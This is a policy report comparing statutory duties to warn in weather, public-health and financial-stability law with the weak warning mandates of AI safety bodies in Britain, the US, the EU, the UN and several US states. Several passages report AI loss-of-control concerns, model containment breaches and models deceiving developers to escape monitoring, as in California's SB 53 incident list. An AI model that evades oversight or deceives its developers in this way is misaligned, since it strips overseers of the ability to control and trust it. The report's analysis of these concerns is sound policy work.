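# Legal duties to warn in weather, health and financial-stability agencies as models for AI

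## What the law requires weather, health and financial-stability agencies to say

In public law, a duty to warn is a legal obligation on a public body to issue a warning when a stated condition holds. (In private law, the phrase covers other obligations, such as a manufacturer's duty to tell buyers about a dangerous product.) Weather services, health authorities and financial-stability committees all work under laws of roughly this kind. Legislators in these fields have had to decide who should warn whom, and when. Anyone drafting an AI warning mandate, a law requiring a public body to warn about dangers from advanced AI, faces the same decisions and can start from the wording of these laws.

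An agency with a power to warn is legally allowed to issue a warning but, unlike an agency with a duty to warn, does not have to. English-language statutes usually use "shall" or "must" to create a duty and "may" to create a power. "Should" recommends an action without requiring it.

For a duty or power to warn to work, the law also has to specify which body warns, what it warns about, what condition obliges or allows it to warn (the trigger), and who formally receives the warning (the addressee). Something must then follow from the warning, even if only that somebody has to pass it on. If the legislature leaves out one of these parts, someone fills it in later, usually the agency.

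Laws rarely define "warning", but Japan's *Meteorological Service Act* (1952) does. In Japanese Law Translation's tentative English version of the law as amended in 2025, a forecast is an announced prediction based on observation, and a warning is "a forecast which is made to warn that a serious disaster may occur". The definition is a little circular, but it makes clear that a warning is about the future and does not require certainty.

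### Weather: the same task under two very different texts

The American statute on storm warnings dates from 1890. Under section 313 of govinfo's *Title 15—Commerce and Trade*, the Secretary of Commerce "shall have charge of" weather forecasting, storm warnings and other jobs, including running seacoast telegraph lines and reporting rainfall to the cotton interests. The National Weather Service does the work by delegation. The section puts the Secretary in charge but doesn't specify how severe a storm must be to require a warning, how confident the forecaster must be, how early the warning must come or who must receive it. It would therefore be hard to identify a term that the Secretary breaches by failing to warn of a particular storm.

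The Congressional Research Service's *Role of the National Weather Service and Selected Legislation* (2016) reads the section in the same way: the Weather Service has its authority to issue storm warnings "at the discretion of the Secretary of Commerce". Yet the agency warns constantly. It had 122 local forecast offices at the time of the report, and from 2009 to 2014 it spent about 70% of its budget on its programme for local warnings and forecasts. So some of the most familiar public warnings in the world rest on a law that doesn't say when the agency must warn. Money, staff and a professional habit of warning seem to be enough without strong legal wording, at least where the hazard is old and nobody gains much from hiding it.

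Congress did use firmer language about the capacity to warn in a 1992 law on modernising the Weather Service, which govinfo prints as a note to section 313. The Secretary could not close, merge, automate or relocate a field office without first certifying that the change would cause no "degradation of service", which the law defined to include any decline in the quality of weather services to the public in that area. This may be the more useful precedent for a new agency, because a duty to warn does little good if a later government can dismiss the people who would notice the danger.

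Japanese law requires the Japan Meteorological Agency to issue some warnings and only permits it to issue others, depending on the hazard and the user. Under Article 13 of the Meteorological Service Act, the agency "must give suitable forecasts and warnings" to the general public about weather, volcanic activity, earthquake shaking, tsunamis, storm surges, high waves and floods. It "may" do so for other water hazards. The agency must also serve aircraft and ships, and may serve railways and electricity companies.

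"Suitable" still leaves much to the forecaster's judgement. Article 13-2, which covers emergency warnings, the top tier, has the tightest wording. The agency sets criteria, in rainfall and other measures, that indicate a significant likelihood of catastrophe. Before doing so, it must ask the prefectural governors for their opinions, and the governors must ask their mayors. It must then publish the criteria without delay, and it must repeat all these steps whenever it changes them. Once predicted conditions meet the criteria, it must warn. The agency still exercises judgement, but it must do so openly and before any particular storm is on the way. When a storm does approach, governors and residents can compare the forecast with the published criteria.

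When the agency issues an ordinary warning, the Act requires it to immediately notify bodies such as the police, the fire authorities, the prefectures, two telephone companies and the public broadcaster. The broadcaster must air the warning, but mayors need only "make efforts" to tell residents. After an emergency warning, mayors must take immediate measures to make it known. The agency must also give notice when a warning is no longer necessary, except for warnings of earthquake shaking. The EU's law on financial warnings has no equivalent requirement. If the agency's Director-General finds a risk of a large-scale earthquake in certain designated areas, the Director-General must immediately report it to the Prime Minister.

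Article 23 bars anyone other than the agency from issuing warnings about these hazards unless a Cabinet Order makes an exception, and anyone who does so faces a fine of up to 500,000 yen. Private companies may forecast under licence, but must make efforts to pass the agency's warnings on to their customers. Another article allows the Director-General to publish the names of violators. Weathernews (2026), a Japanese forecasting company with an interest in the rules, links their recent tightening to false emergency warnings and to baseless forecasts that spread widely online. The Act penalises people who warn without authority, tamper with instruments or obstruct inspectors, but it does not make failing to warn an offence.

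### Health: one party must report, another decides

The International Health Regulations (IHR) are the binding rules under which states report health events to the World Health Organization (WHO). The European Commission's *Annex to the Proposal for a Council Decision* (2024) reprints the articles that the World Health Assembly amended in 2024. Under Article 6, each state must assess events on its territory with a common decision instrument and "shall notify" WHO, by a deadline, of every event that may amount to a public health emergency of international concern (PHEIC), the formal alarm that the WHO Director-General can declare. Article 6 does not require states to tell the public anything.

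Under Article 12, the Director-General "shall determine" whether an event constitutes an emergency of this kind, which requires a decision but leaves the answer open. The procedure towards a declaration starts only if the Director-General "considers" that an emergency is occurring. The Director-General must then consult the affected state, and an Emergency Committee gives its views. If the Director-General and the state cannot agree within 48 hours, the matter goes through a separate procedure under Article 49. The next unconditional "shall" applies only after a declaration, when the Director-General must issue temporary recommendations to states. WHO's *Notification to States Parties of amendments to the International Health Regulations (2005)* (2024) defines these recommendations as "non-binding advice".

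The Japanese definition of a warning concerns a disaster that may occur, whereas Article 12, the health provision, concerns an emergency that "is occurring". An AI law that copied the health wording would create an agency that confirms emergencies already under way. That would be useful, but most people expect a warning to come before the emergency.

The same treaty also requires WHO to withhold some information. Under Article 11, WHO may not make what states have reported generally available to other states until one of several conditions is met, such as a declared emergency, unless the reporting states agree otherwise. This restriction helps WHO get information, because states are more likely to report when they know that WHO will not share their reports immediately. An agency that learned about AI models mainly from their developers would have to decide whether to accept a similar restriction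 in exchange for information.

The 2024 amendments changed "may" to "should" in two places. A state now "should" keep WHO advised of an event that falls short of compulsory notification, for instance because there is still too little information. If a state refuses WHO's offer to help assess an event, WHO "should" share what it knows with other states when the risk is large enough to justify it. Neither change creates a duty, but a body that departs from a "should" can expect to be asked why. According to WHO, the amended text took effect on 19 September 2025 for most states, with a date one year later for four states that had rejected an earlier round of amendments.

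The International Health Regulations put their firmest obligation on states, which are closest to the facts, and leave the decision to raise a general alarm to the judgement of the WHO Director-General.

### Finance: warnings on a finding, reports on a date

Financial law established its warning bodies late, after a failure of supervision. EUR-Lex's *Regulation (EU) No 1092/2010* (2010), which created the European Systemic Risk Board (ESRB), states in its recitals that financial supervision had "failed to anticipate adverse macro-prudential developments", meaning dangers to the financial system as a whole. Responsibility was split among authorities, and no mechanism ensured that anyone identified such dangers, warned about them clearly and followed up on the warnings. The ESRB deals with systemic risk, which in finance means a risk of disruption to the financial system that could seriously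 harm the wider economy. The EU AI Act uses the same term for large-scale harm from the most capable general-purpose AI models.

Two provisions set out the ESRB's duty to warn. Article 3(2)(c) lists among its tasks "issuing warnings where such systemic risks are deemed to be significant". Article 16(1) is stronger: when significant risks "are identified", the ESRB "shall provide warnings". Both phrases are in EUR-Lex's consolidated text of November 2025. Because "are deemed" and "are identified" are passive, neither phrase names who judges the risks. The ESRB itself does, through a General Board made up mostly of central bankers, which decides by a simple majority of the voting members present.

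The General Board decides separately whether to make a warning public. It does so only "where appropriate" and with two-thirds of the votes cast, which is a stricter test than for issuing the warning. Warnings are addressed to the Union, member states, supervisors and similar bodies, so the ESRB can fulfil its whole duty in a confidential letter. In an emergency, the law requires a confidential warning to the Council, where the member states' governments sit. The ESRB's duty is therefore to tell the authorities who could do something about a risk, rather than the people exposed to it. Authorities that receive a recommendation must act on it or explain why they have not, but this rule does not apply to a warning alone.

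The United States and Britain instead impose a duty to report at fixed times. Section 5322 of govinfo's *Title 12—Banks and Banking* lists the duties of the Financial Stability Oversight Council (FSOC), which brings together the federal financial regulators. The council must monitor the marketplace for potential threats. Each year it must also report to Congress and testify on matters including "potential emerging threats" to financial stability. Its chair must appear at a hearing in each chamber.

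An unusual clause also requires every voting member to sign a statement to Congress with each annual report. The statement must either say that regulators, government and industry are taking all reasonable steps to keep the financial system stable or set out what else needs to be done. A regulator with private doubts therefore has to disclose them or sign a statement that denies them.

In Britain, section 9W of the *Bank of England Act 1998*, added by a 2012 law, provides that the Bank's Financial Policy Committee "must prepare and publish" two financial stability reports each calendar year. Each report must assess the risks to the UK financial system, give the committee's view of the outlook, and assess how far the committee has achieved its objectives. The Treasury must lay each report before Parliament. The committee may leave out information if it believes that publishing it would be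 against the public interest.

### When "shall" works like "may"

The verbs in these laws look much firmer in a list than in practice, because what triggers a duty and who judges whether the trigger has been met matter at least as much.

| Provision | Who acts | Operative words | Trigger | Who judges the trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US Code, Title 15, section 313 | Secretary of Commerce | "shall have charge of" storm warnings | None stated | The Secretary, in practice the Weather Service |
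| Japan, Article 13(1) | Meteorological Agency | "must give" warnings | None beyond "suitable" and what a Cabinet Order adds | The agency |
| Japan, Article 13-2 | Meteorological Agency | "must give" emergency warnings | Predicted conditions meet published criteria | The agency, which sets the criteria in advance |
| IHR, Article 6 | Each state | "shall notify" WHO | Event may constitute a PHEIC | The state, with a common instrument |
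| IHR, Article 12 | WHO Director-General | "shall determine" | An emergency "is occurring" | The Director-General, after consultation |
| ESRB Regulation, Article 16(1) | ESRB | "shall provide warnings" | Significant risks "are identified" | The ESRB, by majority vote |
| US Code, Title 12, section 5322 | FSOC | "shall" report and testify | Once a year | Nobody |
| Bank of England Act, section 9W | Financial Policy Committee | "must prepare and publish" | Twice a year | Nobody |

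Every triggered duty requires an agency to warn if some condition holds. If outsiders can check the condition, such as predicted rainfall above a published figure, the agency has no choice once the forecast is in. But if the condition is that "the agency considers the risk significant", the agency can avoid the obligation by not reaching that view, and no outsider can show that the condition held. The agency then usually has as much freedom as one that has a power to warn but no duty. The ESRB's "shall" is of this second kind, and so is most of what Article 12 requires of the Director-General.

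A self-judged duty to warn still differs from a power to warn. If the General Board votes that a risk is significant and then sends no warning, it breaks the law, whereas a body with only a power to warn would not. Silence from a body that "may" warn could mean that it saw the danger and thought it wiser to keep quiet, but silence from a body that "shall" warn implies that it found no significant danger. If a harmful event then occurs without a timely warning, an inquiry can ask how the body reached that finding. Under a self-judged duty, the agency still has discretion over whether it finds a significant danger, but not over whether to warn once it has, and a finding leaves more of a record than a decision about whether to speak. The value of that record depends on who can see it. The text on EUR-Lex makes the General Board's proceedings confidential but allows an account of them to be published,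 so outsiders may never learn what the members thought.

If an agency must warn only when it judges a risk significant, it can also avoid warning by never examining the market or model concerned. Most of these laws close that gap with a separate duty to monitor. The ESRB must collect and analyse the relevant information and rank the risks it finds, and FSOC must monitor the marketplace. The Congressional Research Service's *International Health Regulations Amendments* notes that the IHR require states to maintain core capacities for surveillance as well as report events. A draft AI mandate that copied "shall provide warnings" without the duty to monitor would omit the stronger of the two duties.

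Fixed-date duties avoid the problem of the trigger because they have none. The committee in London cannot decide that this half-year there is nothing worth publishing. But it still controls the content, and a cautious committee can place a serious danger on a late page among many lesser ones. Neither section 9W nor section 5322 requires anyone to issue a warning between reports, so the time between a warning and the event depends partly on where in the cycle the danger appears. That may be tolerable for household debt, which builds up over years, but it is much less so for a technology whose capabilities can change a good deal in six months. The two kinds of duty are easy to combine, with a regular report as the minimum and a triggered duty for dangers that cannot wait.

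### Duty or power, one voice or several, narrow subject or open

The main argument for a duty to warn is that it protects officials from pressure. A warning usually embarrasses somebody or loses them money, and that person often has friends in government. Officials can answer that the law says they "shall" warn, a defence they lack if it says only that they "may". With a duty, the legislature also knows what to ask about afterwards. One argument for a power instead is that if nobody can yet describe the condition that should trigger a warning, a duty will either depend on a vague word or require warnings about the wrong things. Another is that officials under a duty will warn too often if they expect blame for failing to warn but none for warning needlessly. In finance, a public warning can also set off the run it predicts, which is a reason to leave at least the decision to publish to officials'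 discretion.

The wording of these laws doesn't show whether agencies with a duty to warn do so earlier or more often than agencies with only the power to warn. The American and Japanese weather services make a poor comparison because they also differ in hazards, budgets and much else. A better test would compare warnings within a single agency. Under Japan's Act, the same forecasters must warn about some water hazards and may warn about others, but the legislature presumably imposed the duty for the more dangerous ones, which would bias the result. The change from "may" to "should" in the IHR allows a before-and-after comparison, but it took effect only in September 2025. Without such evidence, the claim that a duty produces more warnings rests on a reasonable inference from incentives, and the American weather case shows that agencies don't need a strict duty in order to warn.

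The next choice is whether only one body should have the right to warn. Japan's rule makes sense for tsunamis, because people have minutes to act and conflicting messages that look official could lead to deaths. Having a single source also helps the public learn what each level of warning means. The drawback is that when the authorised body is wrong, slow or under political pressure, nobody else may lawfully correct it. How serious this is depends on who knows the most. A national weather agency has the observation network and much of the expertise. With frontier AI models, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, developers and outside researchers hold much of the knowledge, so a ban on unofficial warnings would silence the people most likely to notice a problem first. In many countries it would also conflict with freedom of speech.

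American financial law, by contrast, requires separate statements from several sources. According to govinfo's text of the statute, besides FSOC and its members, who submit signed statements, the director of the Office of Financial Research must report to and testify before the same two congressional committees every year. The office supplies the council with data and analysis, and its director can raise a danger that the council plays down. This arrangement can be fragile, however. The Congressional Research Service's *Financial Stability Oversight Council* reports that members of Congress have long debated whether to abolish the office. The ESRB Regulation makes less room for separate views. The board alone issues warnings, but when it publishes one, the addressees have a right to publish their reply.

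A law can designate one body whose warnings carry legal consequences, such as a compulsory broadcast or a duty to respond, without banning others from issuing warnings that lack those consequences. Japan's legislature wanted both the designation and the ban. For a field with contested science and private expertise, only the designation looks worth copying.

A duty to warn can cover a fixed list of hazards or any hazard that meets a general standard, and the IHR have done both. According to PAHO's *International Health Regulations (2005)* (2024), the first version, adopted in 1969, covered six diseases, and amendments in 1973 and 1981 narrowed it to cholera, yellow fever and plague. In 1995 the World Health Assembly, citing the growth of travel and trade and the emergence of new diseases, called for a substantial revision, which extended the rules to any potential public health emergency of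 international concern. A closed list makes it clear which instruments an agency needs to buy and when a state has broken the rule, and it keeps arguments about scope short, but it cannot include a disease that nobody has encountered before.

The ESRB's subject, like that of the revised IHR, is open-ended. Under its definitions every type of financial intermediary, market and infrastructure may be systemically important to some degree, so the board can pursue a danger in parts of the financial system that no supervisor had in mind in 2010. But a subject this wide forces the trigger to rest on an imprecise word like "significant". Open subjects and vague triggers tend to occur together, and they almost inevitably leave the agency to judge for itself whether it has a duty to warn.

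Japan's Act combines a duty to warn with a power to warn. The agency must warn about a closed list of hazards that it knows how to measure, and it may warn about other water hazards. An AI mandate on this pattern would require the agency to warn about the few dangers for which tests exist and permit it to warn about anything else. Officials could not then claim that warning about a known danger was optional, or that they lacked the authority to warn about a new one.

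## What AI bodies can and must say today

None of the main AI bodies in Britain, the United States, the European Union or the United Nations has a comparable legal duty to warn. The EU's panel of experts has an express power to warn about particular models, and the UN's panel must report every year. The British and American testing bodies have no warning provision. The strongest obligations fall on developers, who in a few American states must report certain incidents to a public office. The public therefore depends mostly on officials and ministers to disclose dangers from advanced AI, and the British and American governments made different choices about disclosure in the autumn of 2026.

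### Britain: a public warning that no statute required

Britain's AI Security Institute is a research organisation inside a ministry. The government founded it in November 2023 to assess the risks of advanced AI, which it does largely by testing models before their release. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, credit these tests with finding dozens of vulnerabilities, but note that the institute has no legal power to make a company hand over a model. It relies on the companies' goodwill, and Parliament would have to legislate to change that.

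The goodwill looked less certain in September 2026. AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe*, a Press Association story, relays a Financial Times report that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, had withheld its latest model from the institute. The Cabinet Office didn't deny this in its reply, but said that the institute still worked closely with Anthropic and had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release the previous week. The same month, according to Cavanaugh and Camilleri, Politico reported that the White House had asked the leading American developers to keep new models from the institute until American agencies had finished their own reviews. The two reports may describe the same episode. Access resumed after 17 days, but neither the developers nor the White House had broken British law by interrupting it.

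Parliament also had trouble arranging a meeting with the institute. In *Business and Trade Committee meeting*, Byrne (2026), the chair of that Commons committee, complained to the institute's director on 7 September that a July request for a meeting had gone unconfirmed for almost two months. The institute had then offered a date in the parliamentary recess, when members would be away. The committee wanted evidence for an inquiry into AI and the workforce, so this was hardly a suppressed warning. Still, Parliament receives the Bank of England's financial stability reports on a statutory timetable, whereas Byrne had to ask the institute for a meeting by email.

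Then, on 29 November 2026, the institute warned the Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, in a letter from its two directors (De Zoete and Burnikell, *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*, 2026). Burnham read its main conclusion to a committee of MPs the next day: on the current course, AI capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them, with potentially significant harm. The directors believed this but said they "remain highly uncertain".

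*Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026), a Reuters report in The Straits Times, quotes some of the directors' reasoning. AI companies increasingly use AI to build their next models. The directors judged that recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems improve themselves without human involvement, "has come a lot closer in recent months". They also wrote that current safety techniques have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable evidence that they will be adequate for substantially more capable systems.

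The claim about safety techniques is more reliable than the claim about capabilities, because a body whose job is testing models is well placed to know whether there is good evidence that the safeguards will hold, whereas the claim about capabilities is a forecast of future progress. The passages that the Straits Times quotes do not name a model or give a date or probability. A harbour master could not act on a storm warning that vague, but a head of government can do more with it, because work on new laws and treaties has to start long before anyone knows when they will be needed.

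Burnham responded by asking the institute to publish the letter and announcing a Cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair, according to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026). He also promised to put AI at the top of the agenda when Britain leads the G20 group of large economies in 2027, with the aim of agreeing a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety. The institute is to publish details of new international standards before the G20's next meeting, in Miami. Burnham asked AI companies to be transparent, and offered them independent evaluation by the institute and other countries its expertise.

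It is hard to say how far the letter prompted the new policy, because the Prime Minister may have already decided to act and read the letter out to lend authority to his decision. Burnham had spoken to the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind on the Saturday, the day before the letter was dated. Much of the announcement concerns a cyberattack on the Department for Work and Pensions, which the government suspected AI tools had enabled. It also refers to £500 million that the Budget had already set aside for testing frontier models, cyber defence and related work.

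No statute appears to have required the institute to write the letter or Burnham to answer it, and in that respect the letter resembles the American storm warnings. But the Weather Service has issued warnings for more than a century under very different governments, while the institute's letter is a single case with a receptive reader. Burnham had already given his AI minister a seat at the Cabinet table. He also had the letter published. If he hadn't, it would probably have stayed private, and nobody outside government can tell whether any earlier letters were kept private.

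One of the four principles that the Prime Minister's Office lists for an international agreement is that governments and the public should learn of the risks, and that developers should share their knowledge and report incidents promptly. The developers' role is fairly clear, but the principle does not specify which public body would have to tell the public, or when. The Bank of England, which according to the Straits Times had flagged risks from frontier AI models the week before, currently has Britain's clearest statutory duty to publish anything about such dangers, but that duty covers only the financial system.

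### The United States: a center that stopped publishing

The institute's American counterpart also rests on executive decisions. It began as the AI Safety Institute under President Biden and became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation under President Trump. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* describes it as an entity that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick created within his department. It has since been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, after Trump's preferred term for AI.

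An Associated Press investigation, ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), found the center struggling in early November. The government had hired and fired one director within days in April, the next resigned after a few months, and the head of the center's parent institute was filling in. The center had stopped publishing its reports on how safely AI systems performed, and in August members of Congress began asking why. Two former officials said anonymously that the White House had recently asked the center's staff to report informally to one of its offices. Critics feared that officials would tone down findings to suit the industry. Others thought that closeness to the President might bring the center more attention and money. The center's budget of $10 million a year is about an eighth of the British institute's.

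The reason for the missing reports isn't public, and a small staff with no permanent leader might publish less without being ordered to. For someone drafting a law, the cause matters less than the fact that the center could stop publishing without breaking a legal duty. If it had been required to report twice a year, Congress could have asked in August about a missed deadline.

The duties in Trump's main order on the security of advanced models concern assessment and cyber defence. The Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), which prints Executive Order 14409 of 2 June, requires senior officials to set up a "classified benchmarking process" for the cyber capabilities of AI models and to fix a threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". The Director of the National Security Agency decides whether a model has crossed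 that threshold. Developers may volunteer to give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. The order states that it does not authorise compulsory licensing. It does not mention the center, although the officials must consult the Commerce Secretary through the head of the center's parent institute.

Like a duty to warn, the order has a measurable condition, a named official who decides whether a model meets it, and an instruction to keep the measurements up to date. But it does not direct warnings to those exposed to the danger. The officials share their assessments with "AI developers and researchers as appropriate", and the order does not require them to tell Congress or the public that a model has crossed the threshold. Even if the process works, the government could know that a model is unusually good at breaking into computers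 while hospitals and banks do not.

The order partly fills that gap with a clearinghouse in which agencies and companies voluntarily work together to find software flaws, confirm them and distribute repairs. Software users would learn about particular flaws in their systems, though not necessarily about the model that could exploit them. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) adds that the voluntary review could miss models if major developers decline to take part, the definition of a covered model is too narrow or the review is too short. Earlier agreements gave the center's parent institute access to models from Anthropic and OpenAI, but they had no provision for informing the public about the tests and did not cover other frontier developers.

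Congress may yet give the center a statutory basis. The *AI Security and Innovation Act* (2026), H.R. 9363, was introduced in the House on 18 June. The House Science Committee approved it unanimously a week later, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). The bill would give the center $20 million a year. Its sponsor, Jay Obernolte, called that "insufficient" for the center's responsibilities and proposed $100 million, then withdrew the proposal until the right figure was clearer. He also withdrew his proposal to remove a cap on the number of technical experts the center could hire.

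In the House Science Committee text, the Commerce Secretary "shall establish" the center within 60 days of the bill becoming law, but this duty does not cover what the center must disclose. PolicyRisk's *AI Security and Innovation Act*, an unofficial summary, describes voluntary, confidential evaluations in which the information developers share is protected from public disclosure. Like the confidentiality rule in the International Health Regulations, this protection should encourage reporting, but the International Health Regulations allow exceptions, such as in a declared emergency. A bill that protected developers' information without a similar exception could leave the center unable to warn about dangers it learned of from developers.

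Two other House bills would give the center or its parent more information. The House Science Committee's *H.R. 9333, AI Flaw Reporting and Security Enhancement Act* would start a voluntary programme for reporting flaws in AI systems, with a national database. A broader bill by Obernolte and Lori Trahan would require large developers to hire licensed auditors. According to Cybersecurity Dive, the auditors would report their audits to the center. The Washington Examiner reports that developers would also have to report accidents to the center and would face penalties of $1 million per violation. All these provisions send information to the government, and a duty to warn would need a further clause requiring the government to pass some of it on.

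Congress has moved slowly on AI. Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that House committees had cleared eleven AI bills over the summer, but none had reached the floor by 17 September. On 2 December, in *Voters Want Congress to Act on AI. Here’s the Mistake to Avoid*, Arnold and Amdur (2026) were still urging Congress to act.

### The European Union: a power to alert, one model at a time

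Among the founders of these bodies, only the EU has written a warning into law. Under its AI Act, a Scientific Panel of independent experts can send a formal warning, called a qualified alert, to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models. The European Commission's *Article 90* states that the panel "may provide" an alert, so the panel has the power to warn but no duty to do so.

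To issue an alert, the panel needs only "reason to suspect" that a general-purpose model poses a "concrete identifiable risk at Union level" or that it meets the conditions in Article 51. Those conditions determine whether a model belongs to the most capable class and so carries what the Act calls systemic risk. The panel uses an Article 51 alert to notify the AI Office that a model belongs under stricter rules, even if there is no immediate danger.

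Suspicion is a low standard of proof, and a sensible one for a body that sees danger early and has limited means of confirming it. The rules on what an alert can cover are much stricter. Each alert must give reasons, describe the relevant facts and name a point of contact at the company that provides the model. These requirements suit a case in which one model turns out to help people make weapons, but they are a poor fit for the British institute's warning, because the passages made public concern the direction of the whole field and no single provider would be the right contact. A panel that shared the institute's worry could raise it in its ordinary advice but would struggle to put it in a qualified alert. The European body that issued a formal warning about frontier AI in 2026 was the European Systemic Risk Board, acting under its much broader financial mandate.

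After an alert, the Commission "may" use its powers to assess the matter, once it has informed the board of member states' representatives that helps oversee the Act. Article 90 does not require the Commission to answer the panel or publish the alert. It also sets no voting majority; the detailed rules for the panel are in Implementing Regulation 2025/454.

The panel is new. According to the European Commission, its chair is Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, and its 60 members serve in a personal capacity for renewable 24-month terms. Most work in universities, and no more than three may be nationals of the same country. Each has signed a declaration of confidentiality, which could make it hard for a member to disagree publicly with the panel's silence.

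The Commission appointed the experts in June 2026 and called a special meeting on 9 October about incidents in which developers had lost control of models. The meeting also covered recursive self-improvement and how far people can still monitor what models do. Afterwards, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, the panel contributed questions to the AI Office's requests for information to OpenAI and Anthropic. The Office asked the companies about every containment breach by a model, whether the EU was affected and what they had changed as a result. On 23 November the panel met in person for the first time and discussed the scope of its initial work, which covers evaluations, cyber risk, manipulation, weapons risks and loss of control.

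The Commission's account of that meeting mentions no qualified alert. This is weak evidence that the panel has never sent one, since an alert could remain confidential, but a panel still deciding what to work on is unlikely to have sent one. The October episode also suggests why alerts may be rare. By working with the AI Office, the panel influenced questions to two companies about the kind of event that might justify an alert. Such cooperation is quicker than a formal procedure, but it leaves no record of whether the experts thought the danger serious enough to warn about. Because the panel "may" send an alert but does not have to, nobody can demand such a record.

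### The United Nations: a report every year

The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025 by resolution 79/325. Its 40 members serve in a personal capacity. The panel must assess existing research on the opportunities, risks and impacts of AI and present one summary report a year to the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a meeting of governments and others. Under the resolution, the report should be relevant to policy but "non-prescriptive", meaning that it should not tell governments what to do.

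If the panel concluded in the month after its annual report that a danger had become pressing, its mandate would not require it to tell anyone before the next report. It could issue a warning between reports in one of the thematic briefs it began publishing in September 2026, but governments would be free to ignore it. The panel is also limited by its reliance on existing research, because much of what developers know about their newest models is unpublished.

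### American states: developers must report, offices may pass it on

The strictest wording is in state law, and it applies to companies. Since January 2026, California's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (SB 53) has required developers of frontier models to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

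Most of the incidents on California's list have already hurt somebody. They include loss of control over a model or theft of its weights (the numbers that make up the trained system), when either causes death or injury, and harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about. The state would reliably receive a report before the harm only when a model deceives its developer to escape monitoring or controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, and in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

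The Office of Emergency Services must review what developers send. It may pass reports on to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies, after considering the risks to trade secrets and security. The public can't obtain the reports under California's public-records law. From January 2027, the office must also send the legislature and the governor an annual report that anonymises and combines information on the incidents it has reviewed. A reader of that report might learn that models had deceived their developers several times in a year, but not which models or whether they were still in use.

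New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, requires large developers to report a safety incident within 72 hours to an office in the state's Department of Financial Services. When Governor Kathy Hochul announced the law in December 2025, she said the office would issue annual reports. Illinois's SB 315 also imposes a reporting duty on developers.

Like the International Health Regulations, these laws impose a firm duty to report but give the recipient discretion. WHO's Director-General must at least decide whether an event is an emergency, however. California's office never has to make such a finding, so a grave report and a trivial one can end up in the same annual total. The state duties may also be short-lived. Roll Call reports that the draft framework by Obernolte and Trahan would override many state AI laws. If a federal law did so without its own reporting duty, it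 would remove the strongest obligations now in force.

In early December 2026 the legal position of each body was as follows.

| Body | Duty or power to warn | Trigger | Addressee | Required response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | Neither in statute | None | None set; the Prime Minister in November 2026 | None |
| US center in the Commerce Department | Neither in statute | None | None set | None |
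| US officials under Executive Order 14409 | Duty to assess models; no duty to warn the public | Classified threshold for cyber capabilities | Developers and researchers, "as appropriate" | None |
| EU Scientific Panel | Power | Reason to suspect a concrete risk at Union level, or that a model meets Article 51 | EU AI Office | None; the Commission may assess the matter |
| UN Scientific Panel | Duty to report; no duty to warn | Once a year | Global Dialogue on AI Governance | None |
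| Developers under California's SB 53 | Duty to report | A critical safety incident | Office of Emergency Services, or another authority if danger is imminent | The office must review the report |
| California Office of Emergency Services | Power to pass reports on; duty to summarise them | Its own judgement; once a year for the summary | Legislature and governor; other authorities for individual reports | None |
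| Large developers under New York's RAISE Act | Duty to report | A safety incident | Office within the Department of Financial Services | Annual reports, according to the governor |

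## Getting the evidence to the agency that warns

A duty to warn has no effect if the evidence never reaches the agency. Most of the AI bodies described above learn about a new model from its developer. A weather service is better placed because it can observe the weather directly. Health authorities depend mainly on others to notify them of a danger, and some financial bodies can demand data that nobody would have volunteered.

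### Observing without consent

The US National Weather Service launches balloons from about 100 sites, normally twice a day, to measure temperature, humidity, pressure and wind at different heights. Radars detect rain and the rotation that can precede a tornado, satellites photograph clouds, and gauges record rainfall and river levels. These measurements don't depend on anyone agreeing to be observed or disclosing that a storm is coming.

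Weather balloons go up on a fixed timetable, including on quiet days, so forecasters know what an ordinary day looks like and can recognise a departure from it. An agency that collects data only after somebody raises a concern has no such baseline. Overlapping instruments also help forecasters find errors. If a gauge shows no rain while the radar shows a downpour, the gauge is probably blocked.

Weather observation networks are expensive, and they work because meteorologists settled long ago what to measure. Barometers and rain gauges cannot detect a hazard that affects neither pressure nor rainfall.

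### Being notified: when the clock starts

WHO relies on states for evidence because it has no equivalent of a radar network. Article 6 of the IHR requires states to complete the common questionnaire and notify WHO. A state sends the notification through its National Focal Point, an office that WHO can reach at any hour, and must then keep sending case numbers, laboratory results and other details.

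In the text reprinted by the European Commission, the deadline for notifying is "within 24 hours of assessment of public health information". The 24 hours therefore run from the state's assessment, rather than from the first death or rumour. An annex to the IHR expects states to be able to assess urgent reports within 48 hours, but that period starts only once a report reaches the national authorities. California's deadline for AI developers has a similar weakness, since it runs from the developer's discovery of an incident.

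A government that wants more time can investigate a rumour slowly or wait for one more laboratory result. It can also decide that it has too little information to complete the questionnaire, in which case it only "should" keep WHO advised. An outsider would struggle to tell these tactics from honest caution, and a poor state with few laboratories may take just as long without meaning to.

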